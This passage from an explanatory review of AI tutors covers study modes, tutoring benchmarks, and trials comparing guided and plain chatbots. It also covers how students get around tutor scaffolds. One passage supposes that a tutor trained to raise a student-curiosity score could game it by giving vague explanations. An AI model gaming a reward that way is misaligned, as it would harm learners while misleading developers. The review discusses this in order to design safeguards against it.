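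Although the rewards specified no teaching technique, training changed how often the tutor used each one. In the largest model, requests for the student to justify a step rose from 9% to 22% of the tutor's moves, and guiding questions rose from 23% to 41%. The model stopped setting the student independent work. Setting such work is a form of fading, or gradually withdrawing support, and its benefits appear over several problems, whereas each training conversation covered only one. A developer who wants support to fade would have to train on a series of problems and reward what the student does on the last one.

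Neither reward directly counted student questions. Questions could raise the reward only by helping the simulated student solve a problem, and that student has no gaps in its knowledge that it wants to fill. More realistic simulations may help. *StudentSim* (2026) trained a model to behave more like real students and used it to reward a chess tutor. The resulting tutor outperformed one trained with GPT-5.4 playing the student, including in a study with people. But the reward was based on the quality of the student's chess moves and the tutor's explanations. Rewarding curiosity would require a simulated student that becomes curious and loses interest when real students do.

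### Interfaces that make students act

A design can also change how the interface shows the model's reply. In *From Passive Consumption to Active Interaction*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 mark the definitions and guidance in its own replies. The interface covered each marked part with a grey layer, like a lottery scratch card, and students had to rub over it with the mouse to read the text.

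Eight PhD students in computer science each studied one mathematical proof with the scratch-off layer and another in plain text. They averaged 80% on a ten-question quiz with the layer and 77.5% without it, a difference of a quarter of a question. They agreed that scratching helped them focus, and they preferred it to a standard chatbot. With so few participants, the scores show almost nothing, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that scratching may simply have slowed the students' reading.

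The students also asked slightly fewer questions with the layer, averaging 3.75 versus 4.38. This could easily be chance, or the students may have understood more from each reply. It could also be an early sign that an interface can keep students busy with actions that replace asking, such as scratching, which is active but not constructive in Chi and Wylie's ranking.

Some of the participants' ideas were more demanding, such as shuffling the steps of an explanation for the student to put back in order, or adding pop-up checkpoints that require an answer. A checkpoint could also require a question. For example, the interface could hide the last part of the explanation of ice until the student types what they expect it to explain.

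Designers also have to decide whether the tutor or the student starts an exchange. *A Scoping Review of Large Language Model-Based Pedagogical Agents* (Li and Zheng, 2026) covers 52 studies and distinguishes reactive tutors, which wait for the student, from proactive ones, which take the initiative. A reactive tutor can't help a student who hasn't noticed a gap in their understanding, so software that cues students has to take at least some initiative. Of the representative systems that Li and Zheng list, only Kids Ask is mainly intended to give practice at asking questions.

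### Study modes in commercial chatbots

Most students will meet these designs in the study modes of the large chatbots. ChatGPT's study mode is available on every plan and with every model. According to OpenAI's *Using study mode in ChatGPT*, which describes the feature as of November 2026, it may ask what the student already knows, where they got stuck or what they would try next. It starts with a simple explanation and adds detail when the student is ready. It can also quiz students one question at a time and work from their notes or a photo of a worksheet. If memory is on, it can use past chats to adjust to the student.

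Students can normally switch it off by deleting the word "Study" from the message box. Two groups of people can limit that choice:

- Parents with a linked teenager's account can set study hours, during which eligible new chats start in study mode. Existing chats are exempt.
- Administrators of some university and school accounts can require study mode, and the option to remove it then disappears.

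Neither setting covers custom versions of ChatGPT or the folders called projects, so even a student whose school requires study mode may still be able to use the ordinary chatbot. Study mode also sometimes gives a direct answer, and OpenAI suggests that students then ask for hints instead. This helps only students who want instrumental help rather than the answer.

When OpenAI launched study mode, it listed fostering curiosity and developing metacognition among the aims of the system instructions. The features it describes are mostly questions, explanations and quizzes from the tutor, which serve those aims indirectly at best. OpenAI also gives a general notice that study mode can make mistakes and that students should double-check important information. Students can ask follow-up questions, as in any chat.

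In 2025, Anthropic introduced a similar learning mode for Claude, and Google introduced Guided Learning for Gemini. It takes trials to determine whether students learn more with any of these products.

### What tutoring benchmarks reward

Developers often choose a tutoring model by its score on a benchmark, a fixed set of automatically marked tasks. MathTutorBench has seven tasks in three groups. The first group tests whether the model can solve a problem and break it into guiding questions. The second tests whether it can judge a student's solution, find the first mistake and reach the right answer despite the mistake. The third has the model write the teacher's next message in a dialogue, once with a simple prompt and once with detailed teaching instructions.

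A small scoring model marks the third group. Its developers trained it on pairs of replies, counting a reply as better if it was a Socratic question or probed the student's understanding, and as worse if it contained part of the solution. On 482 new pairs, it scored the expert teacher's reply higher than the novice's 84% of the time. A tutor's result is how often the scoring model scores its reply higher than the one a human teacher wrote.

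Solving problems and teaching turned out to be quite separate skills. Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 88% of the problems, but its replies beat the teachers' only 6% of the time. A developer who picked a model by its maths scores could end up with a very poor tutor.

The benchmark rewards tutor questions twice, as guiding questions and as replies. It can't reward student questions in its present form, because the dialogue stops at the tutor's message. It may even penalise some question scaffolds. The reply about candle wax, for example, gives away part of the explanation, so a scoring model that has learned to mark down replies that reveal any part of a solution might well score it below the question about the frozen bottle.

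Newer benchmarks measure more aspects of teaching. TutorMoments penalises too much help but also checks whether the tutor pushes a capable student further. *From Solver to Tutor* (2026) introduces KMP-Bench, which scores maths dialogues against general teaching principles and tests basic tutoring skills separately. *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors* notes that several benchmarks rate hints and questions above direct answers, and questions whether this matches real chats. None of these benchmarks appears to score the student's questions.

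Such a score is feasible. *What Makes a Question Curious?* used a language model to judge whether the user's next message showed curiosity, and its judgements matched those of human annotators about 90% of the time. A benchmark could let each tutor talk to students and rate the students' messages in the same way. But if developers trained tutors to raise that score, the easiest way for a tutor to do so would be to give vague or incomplete explanations, since confused students have to ask more. The score would need a safeguard like EDUARDO's penalties. For example, it could give no credit unless the student ends up with a correct explanation.

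## Do students learn more from a tutor that asks than from one that tells?

Students seem to learn slightly more from a tutor that asks than from one that explains, but asking takes longer, and the benefit has appeared only on problems like those they had just practised. Few trials compare the two directly. Most compare a tutor that asks questions with a plain chatbot, an ordinary lesson or no help. If students with the tutor do better in these trials, the reason may be its questions, but it may also be quicker feedback, extra practice or the lack of an answer to copy.

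Only a later test without the model measures what a student has learned. Students who practice with a model can submit its work, so their practice scores measure how well the student and model do together.

### Guarded tutors and plain chatbots

A guarded tutor is a model instructed not to give away solutions. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) compared a guarded tutor with something close to a plain chatbot at a large high school in Turkey. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the trial in 2025. Nearly 1,000 students from about fifty classes in grades 9 to 11 took part in four 90-minute maths sessions. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, and students practised on a set of problems and then took an exam with books and laptops closed. Every exam problem closely resembled a practice problem.

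The classes differed only in the help they had during practice. Some had only their textbook and notes. Others also had GPT Base, a chat window connected to GPT-4, which was prompted to tutor the student but also to follow the student's instructions carefully. The rest had GPT Tutor, the guarded version.

| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes only | 28% | 32% |
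| GPT Base | 42% | 27% |
| GPT Tutor | 65% | 32% |

The scores for the two AI groups are the textbook group's average plus the tool's estimated effect. GPT Base lowered exam scores by 17%, or about 0.2 standard deviations. GPT Tutor barely changed them, and the estimate is precise enough to make a benefit of more than about 0.1 standard deviations unlikely. The guarded tutor therefore prevented harm, but its students learned no more than classmates with a textbook. They had more than doubled their practice scores, so practice scores are a very poor guide to learning.

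Students with GPT Base did not realize they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done better on the exam than they would have without it.

GPT Base probably did harm because students copied from it. Their most common message was "What is the answer?" The researchers sent that message to GPT Base ten times for each of the 57 practice problems, and it answered correctly only 51% of the time. On problems where it tended to reason wrongly, students' practice scores fell, but their scores on the matching exam problems showed no sign of a further drop. If students had been studying the faulty solutions, they should have been misled in the exam as well. Current models make far fewer mistakes in school maths, but that may not reduce the harm much, since a student can copy a correct answer just as easily.

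The trial can't show that asking questions caused the difference in results between the two tutors, because they also differed in accuracy, in the information they had and in how readily they gave answers. An early version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, prints both prompts. GPT Tutor had to ask for the student's work before helping and could "in no circumstances provide the student with the full solution". It also had to point out mistakes, explain why they were wrong and, if necessary, give the next step. Its prompt contained the correct solution and teachers' notes on common errors, which GPT Base lacked.

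*The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) covers 26,811 students in grades 7 to 12 in one county in central China. Those who used AI chose their own tools. The study had no guarded tutor and no random assignment, so it is evidence only about what happens without a tutoring design. The researchers compared the change in results for each student who started using AI with the change among students who never did.

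After six months of AI use, homework scores were 18% higher and the time per assignment had dropped from 64 to 45 minutes. Scores on monthly closed-book exams were 20% lower. Scores on the high school and college entrance exams fell by 24% and 18%, although the full drop took about two years to appear. About four fifths of AI users finished their homework faster than even the fastest non-users and still got high marks, which suggests that a chatbot had done it for them. The drop in exam scores was concentrated in this group, and scores fell little among AI users who spent as long on their homework as non-users.

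The drop in monthly exam scores is suspiciously large, at 1.4 standard deviations of students' average scores, or roughly half that using the spread within a single subject. Even the smaller figure is close to the 0.79 that VanLehn found for human tutoring. The estimate depends on students not losing interest in school for other reasons when they start outsourcing homework, but some may be. Still, the pattern is consistent with the Turkish trial. Students do worse when the model does the work, and a tutor can avoid that loss by refusing to do it, whether or not its questions help them learn.

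### Guided tutors and ordinary teaching

The most impressive results come from trials that compare a guided tutor with ordinary teaching. *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial at Harvard in which undergraduates had two physics lessons in random order, one in a classroom where they worked on problems with other students and one with an AI tutor built for the course. Oreopoulos and Low (2026), who review the trial in *One Click Away*, describe the tutor as roughly doubling what students gained on a test straight after the lesson. The website Live in the Future reports an advantage of 0.73 to 1.3 standard deviations among 194 students, who spent 49 minutes on the tutor's lesson and 60 on the class, and took the test without AI.

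This tutor eventually revealed the answer, but according to the education news site The Hechinger Report, it was instructed to encourage students to think and try for themselves first. Kestin also gave it the feedback notes he had planned to use in class, and students worked on the same activities in both settings. So the teaching material was much the same, and both lessons made students attempt problems before seeing the solution. The tutor's advantage is more likely to come from what a class can't offer, such as immediate feedback for each student. Strömberg and colleagues add that Harvard students are highly motivated, unlike most of the teenagers in their own study.

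In *GPT-4 as a Homework Tutor Can Improve Student Engagement and Learning Outcomes*, Vanzo, Pal Chowdhury and Sachan (2025) wrote a prompt that has GPT-4 run interactive homework sessions for high school students learning English as a second language. They argue that homework is most useful when it includes both feedback and follow-up questions. Their tutor provided both, so the improvement they report could come from either.

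Oreopoulos and Low also describe a trial of Rori, a maths tutor that students use through WhatsApp, in eleven schools in Ghana. Two sessions a week at school raised scores by about 0.36 standard deviations. Google's 2026 trial of a guided tutor in Sierra Leone found a gain of 0.26. Both gains are useful for a school system with few teachers. But Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues point out in *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (2026) that Rori's sessions supplemented normal teaching, so the students may simply have benefited from doing more maths.

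A trial by Google and the British maths platform Eedi compared Google's LearnLM with human tutors in five secondary schools. When a student's answer revealed a misconception, the platform opened a text chat with a tutor. In some sessions a human tutor wrote the messages. In others LearnLM drafted them and a human tutor checked each one before sending it. The students always believed they were talking to a person. A comment on Eedi's newsletter quotes the results for how well students transferred what they had learned. The success rate was probably between 61.1% and 71.2% after sessions with LearnLM, and between 55.8% and 65.4% after sessions with a human tutor alone. Because the ranges overlap, LearnLM may not have been better, but it is unlikely to have been much worse. Both groups had a live tutor who could ask or explain, so the trial doesn't show whether students learn more from a tutor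 that asks than from one that tells.

A second trial of AI in live tutoring is more relevant. It tested Tutor CoPilot, which suggests replies to human tutors while they chat with students. Oreopoulos and colleagues report that tutors with these suggestions asked more guiding questions and gave away fewer answers. Their students were four percentage points more likely to master a topic, according to Oreopoulos and Low. The least experienced tutors improved most. The students' gains may not have come from the extra questions, because the suggestions may also have made the tutors' explanations clearer or more accurate.

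Other comparisons are harder to interpret. American Science's *We designed an AI tutor that helps college students reason* describes Macro Buddy, which helps economics students reason through problems without giving direct answers. In a course with 140 students, those who used it and also discussed the work with classmates got higher exam scores than those who worked alone. The discussion could explain the whole difference, since King's students also did a lot of explaining to a partner. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) had 334 university students prepare for an exam using a textbook, either with or without an AI tutor. Access to the tutor raised scores by 0.23 standard deviations. One AI group could use the tutor at any time and the other only after reading on their own, so the two groups differed in when they got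 help, not in whether the tutor asked or told.

People can also learn more from help that only tells than from no help. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* studied 274 people practising maths. Those who saw help written by ChatGPT improved by 17%, compared with 1.85% for those who got none. So when students learn more with a Socratic tutor than with no tutor, its questions are only one possible reason.

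### Weak and negative results

Oreopoulos and Low's own trial ran for two school years in 18 Tennessee middle schools. In each school, they randomly chose one or two of the three grades to spend their daily remedial maths sessions on Khan Academy's exercises with Khanmigo, which withholds answers and asks guiding questions. The other grades kept their usual mixture of teaching, worksheets and other maths software. On the district's benchmark test, the Khanmigo grades gained 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations more per year than the other grades. Some students left the remedial programme during the trial, and the estimate for those who took part for the whole second year is 0.14.

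Khan Academy's exercises have produced similar gains without an AI tutor, so they alone could explain the result. Students also used Khanmigo very little. The trial is therefore poor evidence about what students learn when they answer a Socratic tutor's questions, though it is good evidence about what happens when a school makes one available.

*The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues, 2026) found that a tutor lowered grades. The trial, at the University of Maryland in autumn 2025, involved 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors in subjects from English to biology. The researchers randomly chose 15 instructors to add the tutor, which ran on GPT-4o and used course materials selected by the instructor. Among sections of the same course, final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower where students had the tutor. Across all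 courses, the difference was 0.29 and less certain. Students with the tutor also participated much less in online discussions, assignments and quizzes, by 0.90 standard deviations. Students who were the first in their family to attend college lost more than twice as much as the others.

Each instructor could set the model either to teach directly or to act as a tutor, so it explained material in some courses and may have asked questions in others. This was therefore not a trial of a Socratic tutor. Students mostly wanted the model to tell them things. About 74% of their requests were for information, explanations or solutions, 11% were for practice or test preparation, and fewer than 1% were for feedback on their own work.

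The drop in grades may have causes other than reduced learning. A course grade usually combines exams with assignments and participation, so students who skip quizzes can get a lower grade without having learned less. Instructors set the grades themselves and knew whether their students had the tutor, which could have affected their grading. With only 30 instructors, a few strict graders in one group could also shift the average noticeably. The fall in participation is harder to explain away because it was much larger and appeared in both sets of courses. It suggests that a tutor on the course site can draw students away from activities that would have taught them more.

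*Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes a more hopeful study that Jing Liu also worked on. About 6,000 middle school students in Arizona had access to Goblins, a maths site whose AI tutor helps with each step by text, voice or drawing. Those who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 standard deviations higher at the end of the year than similar students who used it less. But the study did not randomly assign students to use Goblins. Some teachers set Goblins problems for whole classes while others skipped the site, and the students who solved more problems may have been keener on maths to begin with. Either difference could explain the higher scores.

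### What the meta-analyses leave out

*A Meta-Analysis of LLM Effects on Students Across Qualification, Socialisation, and Subjectification* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) averages the results of 133 experiments that appeared between November 2022 and March 2025. On average, language models helped students learn, particularly when the model acted as a tutor over a longer period. Effects on students' autonomy and development as learners were more fragile, with improvements only in small, long studies.

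This average can't show whether students learn more from a tutor that asks than from one that tells, because Huang and colleagues excluded every study in which the comparison group also used a language model. That rule makes sense for estimating what a model adds to ordinary teaching, but it rules out any study that compares a model that asks with one that explains.

Comparing different kinds of study doesn't help much either. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, another meta-analysis, found no reliable differences in effect by subject, type of task, length of study, platform or model version. The lack of difference between model versions is odd, though the tasks may have been easy enough for the older models. Another possible reason is that such averages mix tests taken with and without AI. A Stanford review cited by Oreopoulos and colleagues found that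 AI often improves students' work while they have access to it, but that the evidence on what they can do alone is limited and mixed.

### Asking and telling with the same model

*Turning Errors into Successes* reports one of the few experiments designed to separate the two approaches. The researchers recruited 400 American adults online who could not write an equation for a simple fencing problem. Each then practised on three harder ones, about a fence with a gate, a fence with internal dividers, and a fence made of two materials with different prices. After every attempt, the participants got one of four kinds of feedback:

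- the correct equation
- the correct equation with a diagram and a general explanation, which Gemini 3.5 Flash had written in advance
- the same, plus two or three sentences in which Gemini explained the participant's own mistake
- a chat in which Gemini withheld the answer and asked guiding questions until the participant got it right or the tutor had replied six times

In a published example of the chat, the problem concerned a rectangular dog yard with 500 feet of fencing and a 10-foot gap for a gate. The participant wrote x + 2y = 500. The tutor asked what the perimeter would be without a gate, and the participant answered 2x + 2y. When the tutor asked how the gate changed this, the participant removed a whole side. The tutor then asked whether the gate took up the entire side or just ten feet of it, and the participant wrote 2x + 2y − 10 = 500. The tutor confirmed the answer and briefly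 explained why it was right.

Immediately afterwards, everyone took a five-question test without the tutor. Three questions were harder versions of the practice problems. One involved a fence with a missing side, like the one in the screening question, and the last combined several complications.

| Feedback | Harder versions of practice problems | Missing side | Combined problem | Practice time (minutes) |
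|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer only | 41% | 66% | 46% | 6.8 |
| General explanation | 48% | 64% | 41% | 6.8 |
| General and personal explanation | 42% | 60% | 36% | 7.3 |
| Guiding questions | 54% | 66% | 42% | 13.3 |

On the harder versions, participants who got guiding questions scored 9 percentage points (0.24 standard deviations) above the average of the two explanation groups. They did no better on the other two questions. The researchers had predicted that guiding questions would not help, so wishful analysis probably doesn't explain the result. But the result only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.048), and much of the gap comes from the low scores of the group that got personal explanations. Compared with the general explanation group alone, the advantage was 6 points, too small to distinguish from chance with about 100 people per group.

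Surprisingly, neither kind of explanation reliably improved scores over showing only the correct equation, although participants rated the explanations as more helpful. Adding an explanation of the participant's own mistake didn't reliably help either. The two explanation groups may have had too much to read, or beginners may learn as much from comparing their answer with the correct one as from reading an explanation. This experiment therefore compares asking with a weak form of telling, and a better explanation might have closed the gap.

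Also, only the group with guiding questions could try a problem again after a mistake. The tutor led them to the correct answer after 64% of their errors, and people who corrected more of their errors scored higher on the test, though stronger learners would do both. The researchers acknowledge that a program that only said "wrong, try again", with no language model, might have produced part of the benefit. The tutor that asked questions also explained the answer at the end, so the study compared explaining after a series of questions with explaining at once.

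The tutor cost only about 12 cents per participant, but it nearly doubled the length of the session. In the extra six minutes, someone in an explanation group could have done almost three more problems. Participants didn't seem to mind. They found the session with guiding questions more interesting and less frustrating than the explanation groups found theirs, and the drop in how draining and effortful it felt was largest for those who knew least at the start.

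A much larger experiment with children partly answers the objection about time. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* covers more than 6,000 middle school students in Tennessee, who spent a maths period on a practice site called NUMI. All had short videos, instant feedback and worked solutions. Some also had an AI tutor that avoided direct answers and guided them through their mistakes step by step. Separately, the researchers required some students to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on.

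Students with the tutor worked more slowly, completing about one question fewer in the first exercise, but they were more likely to get the next attempt right after a mistake. On a short test a week later, among students who had to get three questions in a row right, those with the tutor scored about three percentage points higher on the material from the first exercise. This difference was roughly as large as the gain from practising the topic, but it was only marginally significant. They did no better on material they hadn't practised.

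Everyone practised during a single class period, so the tutor's students did not get this result by spending much longer on maths. They did fewer problems and learned at least as much. NUMI's tutor was added to the worked solutions rather than replacing them, so the experiment compares telling students with both telling and guiding them. Still, in both experiments, guidance slowed people down, helped them recover from mistakes, and led to a small gain on what they had practised but none on anything else. The gain is probably real, but it is closer to the effect of some well-chosen extra practice than to that of a human tutor.

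Choosing the right problem may matter as much as asking the right question. The Hechinger Report's *The quest to build a better AI tutor* (2026) describes a trial with close to 800 high school students in Taiwan who were learning to program in Python with a tutor that did not give away answers. Half worked through a fixed series of problems from easy to hard, while an algorithm adjusted the difficulty for the other half. The second group did better on the final exam, and the tutor's questions can't explain the difference because both groups had the same tutor. The second group also practised for about twice as long, perhaps because the problems held their attention.

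### Whether students asked more

None of these trials appears to have rated the quality of students' own questions, and none tested whether students asked more questions after they stopped using the tutor. Several did record what students typed. Bastani and colleagues sorted messages into requests for the answer, copies of the problem, attempts at a solution and requests for help. Students with GPT Tutor were much more likely than those with GPT Base to complete a session without asking for the answer or pasting in the problem. This is a shift from seeking answers (executive help-seeking) towards seeking help with solving the problem (instrumental help-seeking), but it happened while the tutor was refusing to give answers, so asking for them was pointless.

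In the Maryland trial, students who used the tutor were more likely than classmates who didn't to say they now asked their instructor fewer questions about the course. The users may have been different to begin with, and the tutor may have answered some of their questions well. But researchers who counted only questions to the tutor would have missed this, and could have concluded that students had become more inquisitive when they had only changed whom they asked.

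Critical thinking has rarely been studied on its own. Huang and colleagues group it with test scores and other academic skills, so their combined average doesn't show whether students became better at judging what a model tells them.

*Turning Errors into Successes* did measure interest. Participants who got guiding questions were somewhat keener to learn more about such equations than those who got explanations (0.24 standard deviations), but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Participants could type questions to the tutor as well as equations. In the published example about the dog yard, the tutor asks four questions and the participant asks none. The researchers have released all the transcripts, so others could check how typical that is.

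## Do students take up the scaffold or go around it?

Students often go around the scaffold. Those using chatbots in real life follow the tutor's lead much less than the students in the conversations developers use to test tutors. When Kapoor and colleagues offered a button that showed the full solution, half the students pressed it. It is less clear whether this harms them, because a student who ignores a tutor's question may be avoiding work or have a better question to ask.

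Low uptake may explain some of the weak trial results, such as those in Tennessee, where students hardly used Khanmigo. In *Do AI course tutors scaffold learning or smooth away the struggle?*, Cardoso-Silva (2026) recalls that in June 2024 Khan Academy's founder, Sal Khan, called AI tutoring the biggest positive transformation in the history of education. By April 2026, he was telling the news site Chalkbeat that it had been a "non-event" for many students.

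### Measuring uptake

In *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors*, Neagu and colleagues used a language model, GPT-5-mini, to score both sides of chats between tutors and students. The model read the chats one exchange at a time and gave each exchange two scores. The paper reports 9,490 chats from nine collections, but its counts of scored chats add up to 9,098.

The scaffolding score runs from 1 to 5. A tutor gets 1 for stating the answer, 3 for giving away part of it or asking a question that makes it obvious, and 5 for withholding it and asking one short question aimed at the student's exact mistake.

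For uptake, the model rated how far the student set the direction, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (completely). The researchers then converted the rating so that high numbers mean following the tutor:

**uptake = (3 − rating) / 2**

The result runs from 1 to −1, and a chat's score is the average over its exchanges. Applied to the earlier question about a frozen bottle, the scale would work roughly like this:

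| Uptake | What the student does | Possible reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only follows | "It cracks", or "idk" |
| 0.5 | Follows and adds something | "It cracks, so does ice take up more room?" |
| 0 | Partly follows, partly changes direction | "It cracks, but what if the bottle was half empty?" |
| −0.5 | Asks about something else | "Why do the molecules spread out?" |
| −1 | Rejects the approach | "Stop asking me stuff and just tell me" |

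A high score therefore doesn't mean the student is thinking. A reply of "idk" gets full marks, while a student who skips the bottle to ask about molecules gets −0.5 for the kind of question a question scaffold should encourage. The scale measures whether the tutor or the student is directing the conversation, so it suits a Socratic tutor better than a question scaffold.

### Uptake in benchmarks and in real use

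Four of the collections are benchmarks, three come from chatbots with instructions to scaffold, and two from chatbots without them.

| Collection | Participants | Scaffolding (1 to 5) | Uptake (−1 to 1) | Correlation between the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Benchmarks** | | | | |
| MathDial | Human tutors, simulated students | 3.70 | 0.75 | 0.08 |
| MathTutorBench | Human tutors, real and simulated students | 3.97 | 0.80 | −0.08 |
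| QATD2k | Human tutors, real students | 3.02 | 0.76 | 0.25 |
| PATS | Simulated tutors and students | 3.60 | 0.59 | 0.08 |
| **Chatbots with scaffolding** | | | | |
| CoMTA | School students doing maths on Khan Academy | 4.05 | 0.68 | 0.09 |
| RECIPE4U | University students revising English essays | 2.43 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| StemChat | University science and engineering students | 2.86 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
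| **Chatbots without scaffolding** | | | | |
| StudyChat | University students doing programming coursework | 1.67 | −0.02 | 0.32 |
| MathsChat | University students studying maths alone | 1.41 | −0.07 | 0.19 |

Simulated students may be too obedient, but that can't fully explain the gap, because the real students in QATD2k followed their human tutors just as closely. Neagu and colleagues suggest that students bypass a chatbot because doing so has no social consequences. Nobody will think them rude or incapable, and the chatbot has no authority over them.

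This is plausible, but the collections also differ in other ways. In the benchmarks, the tutor opens with a question, whereas students start the chats with the deployed chatbots and so set the topic. Age may matter too, since the low scores all come from universities. The school students in CoMTA scored 0.68 with a Socratic chatbot, not far below the 0.76 of the school students with human tutors, although CoMTA contains selected examples of effective use.

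In real use, more scaffolding was weakly correlated with more uptake, at 0.35 across all the chats with scaffolding chatbots and 0.31 across those without scaffolding. But the scaffolding may not have caused the uptake. When a student demands the answer and the tutor gives it, both scores fall, which would produce a correlation by itself. GPT-5-mini also gave both scores in a single step, so one may have influenced the other.

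Two people checked the uptake scores of 282 chats and agreed with 78.9% of them on average. They saw the model's scores before making their own judgments, which probably made them more likely to agree. They agreed with at least 90% of the scores for chats in which the student mostly took the lead, but with only 57% for chats in which the student mostly followed and added something. The scores are therefore fairly good for identifying a bypass, but poor for identifying a student who answers the tutor and then asks a question.

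### How students get around a tutor

The simplest way around the scaffold is to keep demanding the answer. Suppose a student asks why ice floats, gets the question about the bottle, and types "can you just explain it". The tutor asks an easier question, whether the water takes up more or less room once frozen. The student writes "this is due tonight, whats the answer", and the tutor explains everything. Similarly, in a StemChat conversation that Neagu and colleagues chart, the scaffolding score stays high until the student explicitly demands the answer and the chatbot reveals it. A student who succeeds this way also learns to start with the demand next time.

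Students can also get the answer in pieces. *Exploring Student Behaviors and Motivations when using AI Teaching Assistants* (Kapoor, Denny and colleagues, 2026) includes a chat in which a student asks a tutor to write a function that tests for prime numbers. The tutor refuses. The student asks how to check for a prime in C, and the tutor explains the method in words. The student then asks what the "if" statement should look like, and the tutor gives the limit for the loop and the values to return. By then the student has nearly the whole function, even though the tutor never wrote a block of code. The student may have been extracting the solution or sensibly breaking up the problem, and the chat alone doesn't show which.

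Students also went around the scaffold in older software. Researchers call this gaming the system, which means getting right answers by exploiting the software's hints and feedback instead of thinking about the material. *Off-Task Behavior in the Cognitive Tutor Classroom* (Baker, Corbett and colleagues, 2004) describes students who clicked for hints until the last one gave the answer, or entered 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on until the program accepted a number. Baker's retrospective on this research, *Gaming the System*, dates the first report of such behaviour to 1973, when students worked at teletype machines.

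Students can go around the scaffold more easily with a chatbot. A student who gamed the older software had to click through every hint, while a chatbot may give the full answer after one blunt sentence. The chatbot also responds to whatever the student asks, so a student who bypasses the scaffold can get either a useful explanation or a bare answer.

### Avoiding work or making a sensible choice

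The case for seeing a bypass as avoidance comes mainly from older research. Baker and colleagues watched 70 students aged about 12 to 14 use a maths tutor, observing each for 20 seconds at a time from the corner of an eye, and saw 24% of them game the system at least once. Gaming took up only about 3% of the time, but it was more strongly linked to low scores on the final test than any other off-task behaviour. The eight students who gamed most averaged 44%, while 24 students who had started with equally little knowledge but were never seen gaming averaged 68%. With so few students, that difference could be due to chance.

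Boredom is an unlikely cause of gaming, because the students who gamed most were off task in other ways about as often as those who never gamed. Baker and colleagues suggest that they may have cared more about finishing than learning, or may have given up on the steps they found hardest. A tutor that blocks the hints might make students who only want to finish do the work, but would leave those who have given up stuck.

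Neagu and colleagues argue that going around a scaffold is often reasonable. A student who has spent hours on a problem may need a direct answer, and one who redirects the conversation may have noticed what they are missing, which would make the request instrumental help-seeking. The study had no data on the students' goals or learning, so this is only a possible interpretation of its results.

A student who writes "Just tell me" may be stuck after trying the problem or may want to skip the work. To tell which, researchers would need records of earlier attempts and time spent, which would show whether the student had tried. It would also help to know what the student did next, since someone who tests the solution or asks why it works is using it differently from someone who submits it within seconds. The most important evidence would be how the student later does on a similar problem without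 help.

Students who ask for answers may be weaker to begin with, so a fairer test would have the tutor give the answer to a random half of the students who demand it, keep guiding the rest, and then test everyone without AI. If the students who got the answer did just as well, going around the scaffold would not have hurt their learning. The results might well differ between students who had made a serious attempt and those who hadn't, so the researchers should analyze those two groups separately.

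### When guardrails are optional

In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues gave 885 students in an introductory programming course in Australasia three short tasks to do with a chatbot whose guardrails stopped it from writing code. Once they had started a chat, students could choose to press "See Solution" to get a full solution. Their teachers told them that this was allowed and carried no penalty.

Half of the students never pressed the button, and 14% used it for all three tasks. That share was 19% in the quarter of the class with the lowest results on supervised paper exams taken across the whole course, and 9% in the top quarter. Students who used the button for all three tasks averaged 66 out of 100 on the exams, compared with 72 or 73 for those who used it twice, once or never. Only constant use was therefore associated with lower results, perhaps because weaker students needed more help.

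When asked to explain their choice, most students who avoided the button said they valued working out the answer themselves. Others said the chatbot's hints were enough, and some said using the button felt like cheating even though it was allowed. Most who pressed it said they were stuck or wanted to check their work. Others said they were short of time, curious or lazy, and one student asked the teachers not to "give us the option to be lazy".

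The logs show that 37 of the 440 students who used the button first pressed it on at least one task after solving that task, so they were clearly not avoiding it. Time pressure is less well supported as an explanation because, apart from the very earliest starters, about half of the students used the button whether they began days ahead or on the day of the deadline.

The exact share probably wouldn't carry over to another course. The chatbot didn't have the text of the tasks, which made its hints less useful and the button more tempting. But students could see beforehand that they would have to explain their choice, which may have discouraged some from using it. The tasks counted for only 0.1% of the course grade, and students could have got solutions from ChatGPT without anyone knowing.

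### How students rate Socratic tutors

Students who use a tutor that withholds answers mostly say they like it. Farooque, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Guided AI Systems to Foster Problem-Solving and Reflection in Computing Education*, surveyed 88 students about a discrete mathematics tutor that never gave full solutions. About 68 found its step-by-step prompts helpful. But only 104 of the course's 300 to 350 students used the tutor at all, so the survey left out most of those who might have disliked it.

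Heavier users were also less impressed. Farooque and colleagues could match 54 survey replies to usage records. Of the students with the fewest interactions, 75% rated the tutor as more effective than not, compared with 53% of those with the most. Each group had about 20 students, so the difference is only suggestive. Nearly all of the heavy users still found the tutor's guidance helpful and would recommend it, and many wanted more examples and a better interface.

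Preferences also depend on what people want from the conversation. *Exploring Conversational Design Choices in LLMs for Pedagogical Purposes* (Chen, Molnar and colleagues, 2025) compared two chatbots that 41 university teachers used to seek advice about their own teaching. One asked short reflective questions, and the other gave long, detailed suggestions. The teachers engaged more with the questions but preferred the suggestions when they wanted something to act on. Less experienced teachers who were optimistic about AI favoured the questions, while experienced and more cautious ones favoured the suggestions. The questioning chatbot ran on a modified version of Llama 2, and the other was ChatGPT, a newer and much larger model, so differences between the models may partly explain the teachers' preferences.

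The split may exist because experienced people already know what they want to ask, and a tutor's question delays the answer. If so, the same student could welcome a Socratic tutor at the start of a topic and find it annoying a month later.

### What a designer can do

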